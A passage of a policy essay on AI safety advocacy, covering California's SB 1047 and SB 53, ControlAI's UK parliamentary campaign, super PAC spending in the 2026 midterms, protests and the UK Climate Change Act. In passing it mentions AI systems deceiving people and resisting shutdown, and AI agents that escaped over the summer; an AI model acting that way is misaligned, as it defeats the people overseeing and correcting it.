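Leicht also worries about credibility. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht thinks public opposition worked because senators believed it was genuine. A politician who sees 5,000 protesters cares less about their votes than about the millions of people who might agree with them. If he learns that a foundation paid to organise the protest, he may conclude that this wider support doesn't exist. Experts who share funders with the protesters could also lose their reputation when a protester does something foolish.

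Most of these objections have reasonable replies. Leicht wrote that the movement had no single policy goal as ambitious as Brexit, which united people with many different motives. A month later, the October 2025 statement gave it one, a prohibition on superintelligence. That demand may last longer than a threshold based on computing operations, though it doesn't specify what evaluators should test. In response to the concern that other causes could take over the movement, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out that ordinary worries about job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance overlap with specialists' worries about losing control of AI. But a law against workplace surveillance could satisfy many of the same people without making any model safer.

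The accusation that public support is manufactured is harder to answer. Campaigners can say that opponents will make this accusation anyway, which is probably true, but it will do more damage when opponents have evidence.

Leicht instead proposes a set of narrow organisations, each representing a particular group. His example is Encode, which represents young people and has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Artists could campaign on copyright, and unions on labour issues. Such groups can work together on a particular bill without agreeing about extinction risk.

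Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, also takes a middle position. She advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and suggests policies that reduce AI risk while serving a goal the government already has. For example, a minister who cares only about economic growth may still want officials who can assess what new models can do, and one who fears cyberattacks may fund emergency planning. Whittlestone insists that the benefit to the government's own goal be genuine. She also wants advocates to have draft rules ready for a surge of interest, because an alarmed government may want a bill within days.

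### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener wrote two California bills to regulate frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers covered** | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
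| **Safety plan** | Write it, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish it and follow it |
| **Release** | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a public report on risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| **Shutdown** | The developer must be able to shut the model down completely | No requirement |
| **Outside audit** | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
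| **Serious incidents** | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Largest fine** | 10% of the model's training cost for a first violation, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 had the more public campaign. Three advocacy groups, including Encode, sponsored it. Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than a hundred film and television figures, and more than a hundred current or former AI company employees. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

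On the day he vetoed SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop better rules. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed the bill. The group's report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow the report. Encode was again a sponsor, Anthropic endorsed the bill, and the rest of the industry fought it less hard than SB 1047.

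Both Newsom and Wiener credited the experts' report. That supports Leicht's preference for expertise and narrow groups, but the experts might never have met without the fight over SB 1047. Newsom appointed them when he vetoed the bill, which a public campaign had helped get through the legislature. SB 1047 may also have made the smaller 2025 bill look moderate to companies. This is hard to test, because we can't observe how the 2025 bill would have fared without the earlier one.

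The public campaign got attention in 2024 and may have contributed to legislation in 2025, but that legislation left out most of the technical duties the campaign had fought for. Under SB 53, a company decides which tests to run and what result would stop a release.

SB 53 does fix one weakness that the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro exposed, the lack of a deadline for safety reports. It requires a report no later than the day of release, and it makes breaking a published safety plan illegal. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its plan when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation. A company can still weaken its plan, as several have, but it must publish and explain the change within 30 days.

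### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI's British campaign relies much more on meetings than on crowds. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how she and her colleagues, who knew no one in Parliament, contacted members, explained the risk of extinction, and asked them to sign a statement. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, all but 14 of them to parliamentarians in person. About three quarters of the sample were in the House of Commons or the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

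Staffers and MPs who saw ControlAI's draft statement said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten supporters were hard to find, but after 40 or 50, members began introducing their colleagues. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, according to lgonza. Nearly half of those who weren't yet supporters when they met ControlAI went on to sign. The rate would probably be lower among other politicians, since those who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email.

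Mass participation played a small part. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these emails produced five to ten signatures. About three staff members did most of the work.

lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and finds it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians, or fewer than four a month, while ControlAI won nearly eight a month. lgonza belongs to a volunteer community that works with ControlAI and declares the conflict of interest. The comparison also counts signatures on texts that ask for different things. ControlAI's statement mentions extinction, but its only demand is that the government keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful models. An MP could sign it without supporting a ban.

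In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill, with ControlAI's help and the support of 11 MPs. It would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centres would also have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it, which would have changed technical practice. The government later rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

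In September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. Private members' bills rarely become law, and Mondaq's lawyers expected this one to go little further without government support.

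The bill would also leave evaluators with a hard problem, because officials would need to recognise a superintelligent system before it existed, or at least before anyone switched it on. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" the authorities. The bill would monitor and restrict the "precursors" that might lead to such a system, but somebody would still have to decide which test results count as a warning.

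On 30 November, Prime Minister Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that humans must keep control of it. He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. ControlAI had briefed his office, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes his concern to the AI Security Institute and to conversations with the heads of AI companies. The AI agents that escaped over the summer must have added to his concern, and perhaps a cyberattack on the benefits department did too, which Burnham said had used AI tools (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). ControlAI's campaign may have made MPs more willing to listen, but it can't be credited with the speech.

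Burnham's proposals include independent checks on developers, which technical specialists have long wanted, but for now he has only asked companies to cooperate. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* explains that the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement and has no legal power to demand access or stop a release. ControlAI has drawn an unusual amount of attention in two years, which is a decent record for a small group, but the signatures it has gathered have not yet led to a law or obliged any company to test its models.

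### The end of the Center for AI Policy

In Washington, the Center for AI Policy pushed for the government to license the most powerful models after independent auditors evaluated them, and for smaller measures such as protection for whistleblowers. In two years it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. By its own account, three offices accepted changes it proposed to draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more power. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

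Supporters of the Center for AI Policy blamed funders for preferring research to advocacy. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, estimated that American work on AI governance employed the equivalent of about 202 full-time researchers and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. Funders have a reason to be more cautious about advocacy, because a clumsy lobbyist can turn a whole party against an issue, which is worse than wasting money on a useless paper. American tax law also discourages donations for advocacy, since donors can't deduct gifts to organisations that mainly lobby.

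The Center hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lost two founding members early, partly because staff disagreed about its direction. Its closure is therefore weak evidence that funders dislike all advocacy. The ratio doesn't prove much either, because one advocate may need several researchers to supply accurate information. García Martínez wants more money for advocacy but doesn't treat the ratio as the main problem. She reports that British MPs were surprised to learn that nobody programs an AI system to deceive people or resist shutdown. They were unlikely to regulate a problem they had never heard of, even if many papers described it.

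### Rival money in the midterm elections

Within about a year of the Center's closure, much larger sums were going into elections. Most of the money passed through super PACs, American political committees that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation, and its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million raised by Public First's political arm.

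NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 won. Leading the Future had the higher success rate (85% compared with 59%) partly because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without help.

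The most revealing contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost, which suggests that spending by supporters of regulation can't guarantee a seat. The $8 million may not have been the cause, since voters had other reasons to choose between the candidates. The defeat also seems to have mobilised his side. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million.

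By autumn both networks had become cautious. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. One exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in a strongly Republican state.

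Wiener won a seat in Congress, as did Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Democrats won both chambers. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe the result as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's donors, and several winners had campaigned against data centres. This fits Leicht's prediction that easier causes would take over. About 33 of some 45 local measures to restrict data centres passed (Landes 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*), but none of those measures would require a company to evaluate a model.

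There are also signs of the polarisation that critics of a movement fear. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Public First backed candidates from both parties, but its Democrats did better than its Republicans, several of whom lost. Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so these results are weak evidence about AI. A bigger danger may be that AI safety becomes something Democrats talk about while Republicans defend the industry, as happened with climate change. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, a former environmental campaigner, told Transformer that the movement had to avoid this "at all costs".

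Even after its supporters win seats, a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal department had safety rules in place. Both were still in committee after the election, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The House bill would generally cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the threshold Leicht had used as an example of an outdated demand. But it would let the head of the department change the number every year, which partly addresses his objection.

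Candidates may also ignore their donors. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Candidates supported by Public First could likewise vote against an audit requirement if it would cost a local employer money.

### Marches, hunger strikes and the radical flank

Street protests about AI are small but growing. A PauseAI protest in summer 2025 drew a few dozen people. In February 2026, PauseAI and a new British group, Pull the Plug, organised a march in London. About 300 people attended at the peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, which included a discussion afterwards.

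Harry Atkinson, who used to edit film stories, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set up Pull the Plug a few months earlier. The group wants citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence and then reach a decision, to have legal power over how companies develop AI. Such assemblies would be one way to find out what the public wants after it has had time to think, although governments have seldom given them real power.

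Protesters joined the march for different reasons. Many talked about water use and data centres. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came because AI companies were using artists' work, and one speaker talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction. They all accepted the demand to slow down, so Leicht's prediction hadn't come true. But a government could slow AI down to protect illustrators without improving safety evaluations.

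Protesters also disagree about how far to go. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike over superintelligence, including Michael Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's office because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore. Late that year, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist with reported links to Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

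Researchers call the most confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), the psychologist Matthew Feinberg and his colleagues found that extreme tactics, such as blocking a motorway, made people less likely to support the movement that used them. But these tactics can help more moderate groups. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Feinberg ran two experiments with 2,772 people, who read about invented groups campaigning for animal rights or the climate. People supported the moderate group more if they had also read about a group that used radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison.

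A study of real protests had a similar result. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, including Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, surveyed the same people before and after. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional group. The average change was small, and people who followed the news closely may have differed in other ways.

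These findings depend on people being able to tell the groups apart. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates under that condition, but doubts that AI safety groups would meet it, because they share funders and few people know their names. He is probably right for now. Someone who has heard of Greenpeace can distinguish it from protesters who glue themselves to roads, but may not know whether Stop AI, PauseAI and ControlAI are separate organisations.

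The studies also measured support for groups, which is closer to public attention than to a change in the law. A better example of policy change is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked roads in 2021 to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the protests, and the group declared that it had failed. Transformer reports that, according to Social Change Lab, it still made insulation a much more prominent issue, and more moderate groups went on to win policy changes. Those groups had a policy that builders already knew how to carry out, and campaigners for reliable interpretability would have nothing comparable to offer a minister.

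### A climate law that experts doubted

In Britain, a national climate law followed a public campaign for a technical target. In May 2005 Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a law that would force the government to cut emissions every year. According to lgonza, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined, and 412 MPs signed a motion of support. Ministers announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and in November 2008 it became the Climate Change Act, the first national law of its kind.

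Some experts thought its targets were unrealistic. Roger Pielke, who had written about honest brokers two years earlier, made the case in *The British Climate Change Act* (2009) with a standard formula:

emissions = population × (GDP / population) × (energy / GDP) × (emissions / energy)

The first two terms multiply to give GDP, so if the economy grows, the last two together have to fall faster than total emissions. If a country wants to cut emissions by 3% a year while its economy grows by 2%, emissions per pound of GDP must fall by 1 − 0.97/1.02, or about 4.9% a year. Pielke calculated that Britain would need a rate above 4% or 5%, equivalent to building about 30 nuclear power stations by 2015. He concluded that the Act was on course to fail.

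Britain did not build the power stations, but it met its early targets, and by 2022 its emissions were about half their 1990 level. Pielke's arithmetic was sound, but the economy grew more slowly and coal power disappeared faster than people had expected before the financial crisis. The official figures leave out emissions from making the goods Britain imports. The Act probably helped, though gas, European rules and a tax on carbon would have cut some emissions without it. It is easy to trace attention and legislation to the Big Ask, but its effect on what power companies did is much less certain.

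The campaign had asked for cuts of 3% every year, but one cold winter could have put the government in breach of the law, so Parliament chose limits covering five years at a time. The Act also created an independent committee of experts to advise on those limits. One of the committee's first recommendations was to raise the 2050 target from a 60% cut to an 80% cut, and the government agreed.

Campaigners could therefore keep asking for lower emissions while experts revised the numbers, which is roughly what Leicht thinks an AI movement couldn't manage. A law on frontier models could copy the arrangement. Parliament would require companies to show that people can keep control of their systems, and an independent committee would update the tests as models learned to pass the old ones. Its members would have a harder job than the climate committee, which can measure emissions in tonnes. If a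 model passed last year's test but failed this year's, they would have to explain to the public whether the model had become more dangerous or the test had improved.
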